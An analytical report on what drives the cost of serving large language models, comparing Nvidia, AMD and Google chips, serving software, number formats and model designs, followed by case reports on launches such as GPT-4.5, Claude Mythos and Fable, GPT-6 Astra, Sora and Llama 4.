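The H100 and the H200 have the same processor, yet running DeepSeek's R1 at about 100 tokens a second costs nearly five times as much per token on the H100. The difference must come from memory. In the 8-bit format in which DeepSeek released R1, the parameters take up 671 gigabytes, slightly more than an H100 server holds and much less than an H200 server holds. The capacity claim therefore has solid support for a large model, because a provider that had only H100s in 2025 couldn't have matched the price of a rival with H200s at these speeds. Measuring capacity in H100-equivalents would have hidden the problem, because the two chips count as equal in that unit.

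The table doesn't isolate the effect of linking 72 chips, because the rack's chips are also newer. A better comparison is between the GB300 rack and the B300, which Nvidia sells in eight-chip servers, because both use chips from the same Blackwell generation. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* also covers this pair. At 95 tokens a second, the server costs $0.08 per million tokens and the rack $0.05. At 167, the server costs $0.37 and the rack $0.14. At 240, they cost the same. At that speed, each system serves only about two or three dozen requests at a time, so the rack can no longer spread a large batch over many chips.

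Even these ratios may overstate the rack's advantage. Large installations often use separate groups of chips for prefill and decode. SemiAnalysis warns that its dashboard then divides the cost by only one of the groups, so the results aren't directly comparable with those of an ordinary server.

Racks can cost much more per token than servers at high speeds. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens* compares systems at 200 tokens a second. With Qwen3.5, Alibaba's 397-billion-parameter model, both kinds of rack cost more than five times as much per token as a B200 server, which also uses Blackwell chips. With DeepSeek V4 Pro on the 8,000-token test, the GB200 rack costs 2.75 times as much per token as the B200 server, and the B300 server is the cheapest system.

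### Larger models

If memory limits the size of models, bigger models should be harder to run fast, and SemiAnalysis' agentic test supports this. B200 and B300 servers and the GB300 rack could all run Qwen3.5 at 200 tokens a second. None of the systems tested could run DeepSeek V4 Pro or Kimi K3, Moonshot's model with 2.8 trillion total parameters, that fast. Later, the B200 server couldn't reach even 100 tokens a second with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is the same size as K3, although the B300 server, AMD's MI355X and both racks could (SemiAnalysis, *Agentic inference costs*).

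The B200 drops out because Kimi K3 is too large for one eight-chip server. In Nvidia's 4-bit format, each parameter takes about 4.5 bits including scaling factors, so the model needs about 1,575 gigabytes. The server has 1,536, so the provider has to split the model over several servers. Quilici and colleagues think Kimi K3 is in the same size range as Anthropic's largest models. If they are right, the leading companies face the same problem.

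The rack's advantage doesn't grow steadily with model size, though. SemiAnalysis found that with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a B200 server cost 83% more per token than a GB300 rack at 96 tokens a second, but the rack cost 53% more than the server at 159. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Inference Costs* reports that the rack also cost 54% more at 50 tokens a second. These results are not quite consistent, because they put the rack's cost per token higher at 50 tokens a second than at 96. The slower setting should never cost more, since an operator could run the rack at the faster one instead. SemiAnalysis updates its dashboard continuously, and the results at 50 and 96 probably come from different versions of the software.

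Whether the GB200 or the newer GB300 rack is cheaper per token also depends on the test. On what appears to be the agentic test, SemiAnalysis found the GB300 82% more expensive at 169 tokens a second. On the 8,000-token test, the GB200 was 49% more expensive at 157 tokens a second (SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar*).

On MiniMax M3, a smaller Chinese model with about 430 billion parameters, B200 and B300 servers beat both racks on performance per dollar. SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M3 on AgentX* attributes this to software rather than to the model fitting easily on a server: the program that assigns requests to chips became a bottleneck, and nobody had written well-tuned code for spreading this model over many chips. The ratio might therefore change within months on the same hardware.

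### Google's chips and Nvidia's next generation

Google's Ironwood TPU entered the tests in September 2026. *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026) reports that running Qwen3.5 at 100 tokens a second cost $0.181 per million tokens on Ironwood, $0.222 on Nvidia's B200 and $0.276 on Nvidia's B300. Ironwood produced fewer tokens than the Nvidia chips at most speeds, but its hourly cost was low enough to make its tokens cheaper.

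All three chips ran the model in an 8-bit format. Nvidia's chips do better in a 4-bit format, with some loss of quality, but Ironwood doesn't support it. The GB300 rack also remained about 30% ahead per dollar at middling reply times, though the comparison favoured it because Google's public software couldn't yet separate prefill from decode. Google has used that technique internally for years, so Google and Anthropic may get more from Google's chips than outside tests suggest. SemiAnalysis' August line-up didn't include Amazon's chips, which Anthropic also relies on.

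Nvidia's Rubin generation, the successor to Blackwell, had reached only early tests by July. CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips, ran DeepSeek R1 on a pre-production rack and announced ten times as many tokens per megawatt as a GB200 rack. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?*, showed that this figure depends on comparing the racks at 150 tokens a second and using GB200 results from 2025, when the software was a year out of date. Compared with a GB300 rack in July 2026, Rubin produced about twice as many tokens per megawatt at speeds up to 100 tokens a second and about four times as many at 200.

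Rubin also costs more, at $3.57 per chip-hour compared with $1.84 for the GB200. Even at that price, its tokens cost about two-thirds as much as the GB200's at speeds up to 100 tokens a second, and a third as much from 200 to 250. At 350, only Rubin can serve the model. Ibarra and colleagues put 150 tokens a second at about 50% above the "fast modes" that AI companies sell, so most of Rubin's early advantage is at speeds that few customers buy today. They add that R1 is small enough to favour the older racks, and that Rubin's extra memory should help more with agents and with models of several trillion parameters.

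Nvidia's own claims are much larger. Its *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* reports that Rubin delivers up to 30 times as many tokens per megawatt as the GB300 rack on agentic work. Nvidia measured this itself with the AgentX sessions, on DeepSeek V4 Pro at 160 tokens a second, and SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed the results. The GB300 is near the end of its useful range at that speed. In SemiAnalysis' figures, its output fell from 103,380 tokens a second per chip at a speed of 96 tokens a second to 6,914 at 159. A newer system that still works normally at 160 will have a very large lead there, even if its lead at 90 is modest.

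Nvidia earlier claimed that the GB300 rack gave "up to 50x" the performance of the H100 generation at 35 times lower cost (Nvidia). That claim has the same weakness, because "up to" refers to the most favourable point on the curve.

SemiAnalysis also uses such figures in its own headlines. *InferenceX*, an index of the firm's articles, lists one on Rubin with "67x better Performance per Dollar" in the title and "2x more Annual Profit Per GigaWatt" in the subtitle. The profit figure is closer to a measure of commercial success, because a provider can't earn 67 times as much from a speed that only a small part of its customers will pay for.

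### Better software on the same chips

In the 26 days after DeepSeek V4 Pro became available, the output of an AMD MI355X running it rose from 20 to 2,256 tokens a second, and each user's replies became four times faster. SemiAnalysis calls this a 110-fold improvement. Because the software barely worked at the start, the gain is better evidence of how long a new model takes to become usable than of steady progress.

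More mature systems also improve quickly. *Agentic inference costs* compares the cost of running the same model on the same chip, at 100 tokens a second, with the cost 30 to 60 days earlier. In 11 comparisons from the autumn of 2026, the cost fell by between 21% and 81% in ten and rose by 7% in one. The median change was a fall of 53%.

The choice of software can reverse a comparison between chips. With the GLM 5.3 model from the Chinese company Z.ai, AMD's chips cost up to five times as much per token as Nvidia's at 150 tokens a second when both ran SGLang, a popular open-source serving program. Quilici and colleagues concluded that Nvidia would have been cheaper even if AMD had given its chips away. But with ATOM, AMD's own serving program, the same AMD chips beat Nvidia's GB300 rack per dollar over part of the range. They also beat it with Kimi K3, for replies that took 40 to 60 seconds.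 Few AI companies want to use ATOM, because it lacks features they need.

Software can also raise the top speed. In August 2026, a program called TileRT ran GLM-5 on a single B200 server at 340 tokens a second on the 8,000-token test. The previous record was 181, on a 72-chip GB300 rack. SemiAnalysis calculates that a B200 server could read the active parameters from memory 3,047 times a second, so memory speed isn't the limit here. The chips spend most of their time starting and synchronizing thousands of small programs, one after another. TileRT combines these into one program that stays on the chips for the whole reply. This agrees with Erdil's conclusion that delays, not memory speed, cap the speed of replies to short inputs.

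TileRT serves one user at a time, and its engineers have to rework it for each new architecture. Still, Z.ai and the Chinese electronics maker Xiaomi already use it to sell faster versions of their models, and neither had to buy special chips.

### Number formats

Chips can store and multiply numbers at different levels of precision. With fewer bits per parameter, a chip has less to read from memory, and if it has suitable circuits, it can also do more multiplications at once. On the B200, Kimi K2.5 is 2.45 to 2.74 times cheaper per token in Nvidia's NVFP4 format than in INT4, an older 4-bit format. Both formats save about the same amount of memory, but the B200 has circuits that multiply NVFP4 numbers directly.

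The H200 has no such circuits. The B200 with NVFP4 is 2.71 to 2.95 times cheaper than the H200 with INT4. Dividing the two ranges shows that a B200 using the old format is only about 10% cheaper than an H200. Nearly all the savings from the newer chip therefore come from the format, but a provider has to buy the newer chip to get them. SemiAnalysis found much the same with GLM-5. The new generation of chips brought a gain of about 1.2 times, and the 4-bit version of the model, with software tuned for it, brought another 2.4 to 3.0 times.

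### Changes to the model's design

Some changes alter the model itself, so the developer has to make them. One is multi-token prediction, which trains the main model with extra output layers that draft several tokens ahead. Speculative decoding then no longer needs a second model. *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)* (2026) reports that this cut the cost on a GB300 rack at 150 tokens a second from about $2.35 to $0.11 per million tokens, with no measurable loss of accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems. The twentyfold gain is again for a high speed, which the rack could barely reach without drafting.

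Designers can also shrink the KV cache so that more tokens fit in a server's fast memory. When Quilici and colleagues ran DeepSeek V4 Pro, a B300 server could keep 43 million tokens of conversation in fast memory and a B200 server 22 million, although the B300 has only 50% more memory. The model's parameters take up about 900 gigabytes on either server, which leaves about 640 gigabytes on the B200 and 1,400 on the B300. With 384 sessions running on the B300, 91% of input tokens were already in fast memory, compared with 73% on the B200 with half as many sessions. A design that needed half as much cache per token would have doubled the number of tokens the B200 could hold, which is about the same gain as moving to the B300.

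The best way to shrink the cache depends on the workload. DeepSeek-V3's compressed cache, which Erdil credited with a sixfold saving on long inputs, makes each output token cheaper but needs more arithmetic in prefill. That tradeoff suits models that write long answers. Agents read a lot and write little, and most leading open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, have switched to designs based on grouped-query attention, in which several parts of the attention step share one stored record. Kimi K3 instead replaces the growing cache with a fixed-size summary in about three out of four layers. Serving software has to save a copy of that summary about every 32,000 tokens to be able to resume a conversation from the middle, and memory use still grows with the conversation.

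The clearest link between a design and a price came from DeepSeek in September 2025. Its V3.2-Exp model uses a lightweight test to select about 2,000 relevant earlier tokens, and compares each new token only with those instead of with every earlier one. To isolate the effect of this change, DeepSeek trained the model in the same way as its predecessor, V3.1-Terminus, and reported roughly equal benchmark scores. On the day of the release, it cut its prices by more than half, with output tokens falling from $1.68 to $0.42 per million. DeepSeek could have given up some profit as well, but the timing and the matched training make it likely that most of the cut came from the design.

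A mixture of experts brings its gain at the training stage. *Parameters vs FLOPs*, the January 2025 study behind Nesov's figures, expresses the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, as a formula with five terms:

Loss = a/N^α + b/D^β + c/(1−S)^λ + j/((1−S)^δ × N^γ) + e

N is the total number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and S the share of experts that a token doesn't use, so 8x sparsity means S is about 0.875. The first two terms fall as the model and its training data grow. The next two account for sparsity, alone and combined with size, and e is the error that no amount of training removes. The Greek letters and remaining constants come from fitting the formula to many small training runs.

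Sarkar and colleagues repeated the exercise on their own models, with a slightly different definition of sparsity. As sparsity rose, the best model for each of five training budgets predicted text better. It also had more total parameters but fewer active ones, so it needed less arithmetic per token.

### Which has lowered costs more

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. It also estimates that AI chips become about 30% more cost-effective a year. If the effects of better chips and everything else multiply, chips account for a factor of 1.3 and everything else for a factor of ten. Better chips would then explain about a tenth of the fall on a logarithmic scale.

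Other estimates also show prices falling, but at different rates. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year, and cites work by other researchers with results from 3-fold a year on one mathematics test to 24-fold on another. To estimate progress in algorithms, it looked only at open-weight models, for which competition between providers keeps profit margins thin, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. This left a fall of about threefold a year. The rest came from hardware and from changes in profit margins, which aren't technical progress.

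OpenAI's recent models are a more extreme case. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, found in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Sol matched the overall score of GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task. The models came out about two months apart. At 30% a year, chips improve by less than 5% in that time, so new chips can have contributed very little to the saving. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how it made Sol cheaper. The cost per task depends on OpenAI's prices and on how many tokens the model writes, so a smaller model, shorter answers and a thinner margin could all have contributed.

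The 30% figure probably understates what chips have done for large models, because it measures price against peak arithmetic speed, while decode depends on memory. At 30% a year, tokens should have become about 1.9 times cheaper in the roughly two and a half years between the H100 and the GB200 rack. In measurements of DeepSeek R1, they were 7 times cheaper at 54 tokens a second and 20 times cheaper at 100. Part of the excess comes from new number formats and better software, but a provider that kept its H100s would have missed much of it. A calculation that uses 30% nonetheless attributes all of it to algorithms.

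### Why the two effects can't be fully separated

The B200 and its 4-bit format are each worth much more in combination with the other, so the credit each gets depends on which is counted first, and either order is correct. Counting the chip first credits it with a 10% gain and the format with a factor of 2.5 or more. Counting the format first gives it little credit, because it brings little on the old chip, and gives the new chip nearly all the credit.

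Some of the measured advantage of Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 rack comes from the design of the model it runs. Kimi K2.5 is a mixture-of-experts model, and engineers can spread its experts over 16 chips in the rack with fast links between them. The rack reached a peak of 12,587 tokens a second per chip, compared with 4,021 on B200 servers with the same generation of chip. A dense model has no experts to spread, so it would gain less.

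*The Hardware Lottery*, a 2020 essay by Sara Hooker, a computer scientist then at Google, argues that a research idea often wins because it suits the hardware and software of its time, and that better ideas may lose because they don't. The main ideas behind deep neural networks were known by the late 1980s, but they weren't practical until researchers could use chips, originally developed for video games, that did enough arithmetic in parallel.

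The benchmarks show the lottery playing out over weeks. The H100 and H200 ran Kimi K3 badly in the summer of 2026, partly because the model is huge and partly because nobody had written the code it needed on those chips. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* describes such a gap between chip generations as "partly a generation gap in engineering attention". Nvidia puts the GB300's lead over the H200 at up to 15 times with one model and 80 times with Kimi K3, and some of the difference between those figures must come from the missing code. Quilici and colleagues similarly blame AMD's poor showing with MiniMax M3 on managers who rewarded engineers for tuning short conversations rather than long ones.

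Software improvements and published model designs spread between companies more easily than hardware, which affects who wins. SemiAnalysis counted more than 70 improvements to open-source serving software that its agentic benchmark had prompted by August, and any provider with the same chips can install them. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish their designs, so rivals can copy them in their next models. Orders for racks of chips take much longer to fill. But a company also needs compute to discover a better design, because it must train many trial models. OpenAI and Anthropic keep most of their designs to themselves, and any lead they have in design may partly result from having had more compute a year or two before.

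## Case reports: product launches limited by serving cost or capacity

Outsiders can't test OpenAI's or Anthropic's models on different chips, but they can see what each company charges for a new product, who gets access first, and usually the company's stated reasons. If large models are as expensive to serve as the calculations suggest, some products should have launched with high prices, slow replies or waiting lists, or been withdrawn early.

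Serving cost or capacity seems at first to have limited five product launches in 2025 and 2026. The sixth case, Meta's Llama 4, is a contrast because Meta had plenty of chips.

| Product | Launch | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Speed | Chips in service at the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | $75 / $150 | "Medium" on OpenAI's own scale | Eight-chip Nvidia servers, few racks |
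| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | $15 / $75 | No official figure | Amazon, Google and Nvidia chips |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | $5 / $25 | No official figure; 40–45 tokens a second for the later Opus 4.7 | The same, with many more Amazon chips |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | $25 / $125 | No official figure | The same three kinds |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | $10 / $50 | 108 seconds to the first token | The same, plus Colossus 1 |
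| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | $10 / $50 | "Fast" on OpenAI's own scale | 72-chip Nvidia racks |
| Sora 2 (video) | September 2025 | From $0.10 per second of video | No official figure | No official figure |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | Free to download | Depends on the host | H100 servers |

### GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model so far, on 27 February 2025. ChatGPT Pro subscribers, who paid $200 a month, got it that day, as did developers who use OpenAI's models in their own programs through its API. Subscribers at $20 a month had to wait. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, explained on X that the company had been growing a lot and was "out of GPUs", meaning AI chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI has run out of GPUs, says Sam Altman* (2025), he promised to add tens of thousands the next week and then open the model to the cheaper plan.

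The order in which customers got access fits a shortage. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 Preview (Deprecated)* lists the price at $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens. Glenn Lockwood, an engineer who writes about supercomputers, found that this was 15 times the input price and 10 times the output price of the GPT-4o version that ran in ChatGPT. Few developers would use such a model carelessly. Subscribers pay the same fee however much they use, so the company has to limit their use. In Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*, AI policy researcher Lennart Heim explains that someone who uses AI ten times as heavily costs the provider roughly ten times as much, which a flat fee doesn't cover.

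In its launch announcement, *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI called the model "very large and compute-intensive" and wrote that it hadn't decided whether to keep the model in the API, because it had to balance current products against building future ones.

Nesov guesses that GPT-4.5 had about 7 trillion total parameters, the compute-optimal size for the chips OpenAI probably trained it on. The model came too early for GB200 racks, so the best Nvidia system for serving it was the eight-chip B200 server. By his method, the model in a 4-bit format would have taken up 47% of the memory of five such servers. Reading the parameters and caches on each server in turn would have taken 68 milliseconds per pass. With a threefold gain from speculative decoding, each user would have received at most 44 tokens a second.

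The same calculation would give about 13 tokens a second at 30% of peak memory speed, the figure Epoch AI inferred from benchmarks. This estimate depends heavily on Nesov's guess about GPT-4.5's size, and he adds that the model was probably smaller than he thinks if it ran faster than 44 tokens a second before the racks arrived.

In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and gave developers three months' notice that it would remove GPT-4.5 from the API on 14 July. OpenAI explained in *Introducing GPT-4.1 in the API* that the new model matched or beat GPT-4.5 on many important tasks at much lower cost and with much less delay. GPT-4.1 cost $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens. It solved 54.6% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test made from real software bugs, compared with 38.0% for GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 still scored higher on some tests, with 69.5% against 66.3% on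 a set of graduate-level science questions and 43.8% against 38.3% on following instructions over several turns, but it cost 37 times as much for input and 19 times as much for output.

The best rival explanation is that GPT-4.5 wasn't good enough. OpenAI had by then begun selling reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. In OpenAI's own launch figures, GPT-4.5 scored 36.7% on a mathematics contest, while o3-mini, a small reasoning model, scored 87.3%. Simon Willison's *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* cites an independent coding test on which it scored 45%, below DeepSeek V3 at 48% and Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7 at 60% or more. OpenAI's testers did prefer its answers to GPT-4o's in 57% to 63% of comparisons, depending on the type of question. Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 could be the last of its kind* (2025) reports that Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research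 officer, concluded that training ever larger models was no longer the best use of compute in 2025. Lockwood's notes on a discussion among the model's builders include the remark that OpenAI had been short of compute up to GPT-4, and that data began to be one of the limits with GPT-4.5.

But GPT-4.5's lack of reasoning may have resulted from the cost of serving it. OpenAI expected large models like GPT-4.5 to become a stronger base for reasoning, but a reasoning model writes thousands of tokens for a hard question. A chain of thought of 10,000 tokens takes nearly four minutes at 44 tokens a second and almost thirteen at 13 tokens a second. At GPT-4.5's price, it would cost $1.50. Training a model to reason also requires it to write many such chains. OpenAI could afford to train and serve a small reasoning model, but perhaps not one the size of GPT-4.5.

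OpenAI never released a reasoning version of GPT-4.5, even after GB200 racks became plentiful, which counts against that argument. Nesov, whose theory predicts that it could have, notes this but doesn't explain it. By then OpenAI may have had newer and better models to run on the racks. The shortage in February 2025 was real, since Altman had no reason to invent a delay for paying customers, but it is much less certain that the shortage also ended the product.

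### The fall in Claude Opus prices

In May 2025, Anthropic charged $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 4, its largest model. It charged the same for Opus 4.1 in August, then $5 and $25 for Opus 4.5 in November. Opus 4.6 had the same price as Opus 4.5 in February 2026, 67% less than Opus 4.1 according to WaveSpeed, a company that sells access to AI models.

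Anthropic presented the price cut as a way to bring Opus to more people, and it also removed the Opus-specific limits from its subscription plans. Removing the limits suggests that the model had become cheaper to run. If Anthropic had only accepted a lower profit margin, each token would have used as much chip capacity as before, and Anthropic would still have needed the limits.

New hardware is one possible reason. In October 2025, Amazon opened Project Rainier, a group of data centers with nearly 500,000 of its Trainium 2 chips, for Anthropic's use. Each 64-chip system has about 6 terabytes of memory, more than nine times as much as an H100 server. By Nesov's reasoning, a developer can serve a large model more cheaply by moving it from ordinary servers to such systems.

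However, Anthropic continued to charge $15 and $75 for Opus 4.1 after Opus 4.5 came out, and cheaper hardware should have reduced the cost of serving both. Opus 4.5 may therefore have been cheaper by design, with fewer active parameters or a smaller KV cache. Or Anthropic may have kept the old price high to move customers to the new model, a common practice that requires no technical explanation.

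Competition could also account for much of the cut. Google had released Gemini 3 Pro six days earlier at $2 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens, and OpenAI's GPT-5 cost less. At its old price, Opus would have cost more than six times as much as Gemini for output. Anthropic hasn't disclosed the size of either Opus model, so the price cut doesn't clearly show whether better chips, a better design or a smaller margin was responsible.

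### Claude Mythos and Fable

A data leak in March 2026 revealed that Anthropic had a more powerful model than Opus. In a leaked draft announcement quoted by WaveSpeed, Anthropic called the model "very expensive for us to serve". When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, it gave safety as the reason for restricting access. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic considered the model strikingly good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. Only the members of Project Glasswing, a small group of security teams and companies that maintain critical software, could use it. They paid $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of Opus 4.6.

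A shortage of suitable chips would have led to the same restriction. If Mythos Preview has about 10 trillion parameters, the size Nesov thinks a 2026 developer would want, it would need seven B200 servers in a 4-bit format, and by his formula each user would get at most 31 tokens a second. Anthropic had better systems in Amazon's 64-chip groups, but Nesov guessed in April that serving the model on them would still cost at least twice as much as on Google's Ironwood chips. Anthropic was due to receive most of its Ironwood chips later in the year.

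This argument has gaps. Amazon and Microsoft also offered Mythos Preview on their clouds, which don't use Google's chips, so the model can't have depended on those chips. The Glasswing price may not have reflected costs. Anthropic was giving a few partners early access to repair their software, and a high price would have discouraged them from wasting tokens. Public information doesn't show how much of the April restriction was due to safety and how much to capacity.

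The June launch is more informative. On 9 June, Anthropic released the next version under two names. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers (separate AI systems that look for misuse) that pass risky requests about hacking, biology or chemistry to the less capable Opus 4.8. Claude Mythos 5 is the same model with some of those safeguards removed. Both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Dianne Na Penn, who leads product management for research at Anthropic, told Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, that the timing was "very much due to us feeling more confident with our safety guardrails".

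Mythos 5 and Fable 5 run the same model, so comparing their restrictions helps separate safety motives from capacity motives. Mythos 5 needs the same chips as Fable 5 and sells at the same price, yet Anthropic reserved it for vetted partners. Safety can explain that restriction, but a capacity shortage can't. With Fable 5, developers who paid by the token had access without a time limit from the first day. Subscribers on flat-rate plans could use it at no extra charge only until 22 June, after which they would have to buy credits. Safety can't explain this difference, because the classifiers in Fable 5 apply to every customer and those who paid by the token had no time limit. Anthropic wrote that it would extend the subscribers' period "if capacity allows" and return the model to subscription plans once it had enough capacity.

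Penn's explanation of the timing is harder to check. Between April and June, Anthropic both improved its safeguards and gained the use of Colossus 1. That data center has mostly eight-chip H100 servers, which are poorly suited to a very large model, but Anthropic could have moved smaller models there and freed its better systems for Fable. Outsiders can't tell which change made the release possible, and the release may have needed both.

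The subscription offer would have shown how many people wanted Fable 5 at no extra cost, but it lasted only three days. On 12 June, Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers because the US government had used its export-control powers to order the company to suspend access for foreign nationals, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported the shutdown the next day. Anthropic later restored both models. Anyone who saw this gap in availability but didn't know about the order could easily have mistaken it for a capacity failure.

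Prices fell again in later versions. In September, Anthropic kept the basic price for Fable 5.1 but cut by 75% the charge for input the model has already processed, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). That charge matters most to customers who run agents. Mythos 5.2 starts at $8 for input and $40 for output, though only vetted users can buy it, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Output from the most capable Mythos model became 68% cheaper within the year.

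Better chips may explain part of that fall, but the first step, from $125 to $50 per million output tokens, took only two months. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as comparable to the preview or somewhat stronger. The company must have changed the model or its serving software, moved it to other chips or started from a price well above cost. *Behold Mythos!* reports the 108-second wait before Fable 5's first token but lists the model's architecture and parameter count as undisclosed. The wait is also hard to interpret, because a reasoning model spends much of it writing a chain of thought that the user doesn't see.

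### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra to add more tests after determining that the model might reach the "critical" level of hacking ability defined in the company's internal rules. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human help. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Astra became the first OpenAI model with that rating, and that the company reserved the model's strongest hacking capabilities for a small group of trusted testers.

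OpenAI also limited who could use Astra at its launch on 3 September, giving it first to selected organizations in a program called Daybreak Access and promising it to paying ChatGPT users and developers "in the coming days". Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Apologises For 'Messy' ChatGPT-6 Astra Rollout* describes the first group as business customers of OpenAI's cybersecurity platform. The AI Downside's *'A Very Efficient Way to Burn Your Money'* (2026) quotes an OpenAI employee who goes by Tibo on the reason for the wait. Tibo wrote that opening Astra to all subscribers on the $20 plan, and not only to those on more expensive plans, would take a few days while "many novel systems" came up to scale. This differs from a worry about hacking, which could also explain starting with people who defend computer systems. Altman apologized to the subscribers left waiting, and OpenAI reset their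 usage allowances as compensation.

After the wider release, capacity became the problem. On 11 September, OpenAI stopped accepting new customers for its $200 plan until it could add capacity, because demand for Astra was straining its systems. Osmonbekov (2026), in *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups*, notes that the company's compute had grown 9.5-fold since 2023. Safety concerns can't explain the pause, because existing customers on the plan kept access to the same model.

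The pause is good evidence that OpenAI was short of capacity, because the company turned away people who were ready to pay $200 a month. Five months earlier, it had told investors that it held a large advantage in compute, yet it could not serve everyone who wanted its best product. OpenAI's description of the demand as "unprecedented" is weaker evidence, since such statements are also advertising. Turning customers away may have cost OpenAI less than it seems, since a heavy user on a flat-rate plan can consume more than $200 worth of compute a month.

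OpenAI trained Astra, which remained its flagship line through the autumn, on more than 100,000 chips at its Stargate site in Texas, in its largest training run to date. Yet OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a price of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, and rates the model's speed as "Fast". GPT-4.5 cost 7.5 times as much for input and three times as much for output. In the eighteen months between the two launches, OpenAI filled the Texas site with GB200 and GB300 racks. Under Nesov's argument, such a change should lead to a cheaper, faster flagship. But a smaller model with a better design would also be cheaper and faster, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed Astra's size.

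### Sora

A product can lose its chips even when chips are not scarce in absolute terms. On 30 September 2025, OpenAI launched Sora 2, a model that makes short videos with sound, and an app for sharing them. Developers paid from $0.10 per second of video, while app users could make a number of videos for free. Within a month, Bill Peebles, who led the project, wrote on X that Sora's economics were unsustainable, and OpenAI began selling extra videos to its heaviest users.

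By spring 2026, OpenAI was closing Sora. Scientific American reported the closure alongside the growth of Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, which had reached four million developers a week. Ojha treats Sora as an early sign of a new kind of market, in which a company can build an impressive product that people want and still drop it because it costs too much to run. But even Ojha writes that OpenAI shelved Sora only "in part" to free compute.

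The rival explanation is weak demand. Sora's app reached a million downloads within its first week, but outside estimates showed downloads falling over the winter. A video app that people open less often each month, pay little for and fill with copies of famous characters is a poor business however much compute is available. OpenAI also had reason to narrow its product range at the time, since businesses were spending heavily on coding tools and Anthropic was winning many of those customers.

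These two explanations are closely related. OpenAI had chips for Sora but decided they would earn more in Codex. It would have faced the same choice with twice as many chips, as long as coding customers could have used those too. Such decisions depend on how much revenue each product earns per chip-hour. A shortage raises the revenue a product must earn to keep its chips, because every chip then has a better alternative use, but a product with enough paying users would still have earned that much. Sora therefore supports the capacity claim in the sense that compute had a high opportunity cost inside OpenAI. It does not support the claim that compute decides the winner, since OpenAI had more compute than Anthropic and still gave up a product to compete with Anthropic in coding.

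### Llama 4

Meta had about as much hardware as anyone when it released Llama 4 on 5 April 2025. In 2024, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta would have compute equal to nearly 600,000 H100s by the end of the year and was training Llama 4 on a cluster of more than 100,000. Nesov assumes a cluster of the same size for the best models of 2025. Much of Meta's total went to ranking posts and advertisements, but the part reserved for Llama matched its rivals' training systems.

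The first two models, Scout and Maverick, were open-weight, so Meta set no price and developers did not have to wait for access. Meta estimated that Maverick would cost between $0.19 and $0.49 per million tokens to serve, input and output combined, far less than the prices of the leading hosted models. Maverick had 400 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active, and fitted on a single H100 server.

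Even so, the reception was poor. Maverick had ranked second on LMArena, a site where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, but Meta had submitted a special version tuned for conversation. The downloadable version ranked far lower when the site tested it. Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, attributed the uneven quality that users reported to outside hosts needing time to get their software right, and denied a rumour that Meta had trained the models on benchmark questions. Meta also announced a larger model, Behemoth, with nearly 2 trillion total parameters, then postponed it and never released it. In June, Meta spent $14.3 billion on a stake in the data company Scale AI and put Scale's founder in charge of a new AI laboratory.

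Llama 4 was not among the best models of 2025, despite Meta's large supply of compute. Meta responded by spending money on people and reorganizing its research, which suggests it saw the fault there. This counts against the winner claim, at least in its simplest form, but not against the capacity claim, because chips can be necessary without being enough.

Hardware did shape Llama 4 in that Meta chose sizes that would fit on a single chip or a single server. As a result, Maverick has about a fiftieth of the active parameters that Nesov's formula recommends for a cluster as large as Meta's. DeepSeek, with far fewer chips, gave its V3 model more than twice as many active parameters as Maverick. Llama 4 might have been much better if Meta had designed it for its training compute instead of its users' servers. Behemoth, with 288 billion active parameters, came closer to that design, but its total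 parameter count exceeded Nesov's bound for H100 servers, and Meta intended it mainly for teaching smaller models. Meta had ample compute for training, but its customers' hardware was as limited as everyone else's.

### How far launches can settle the question

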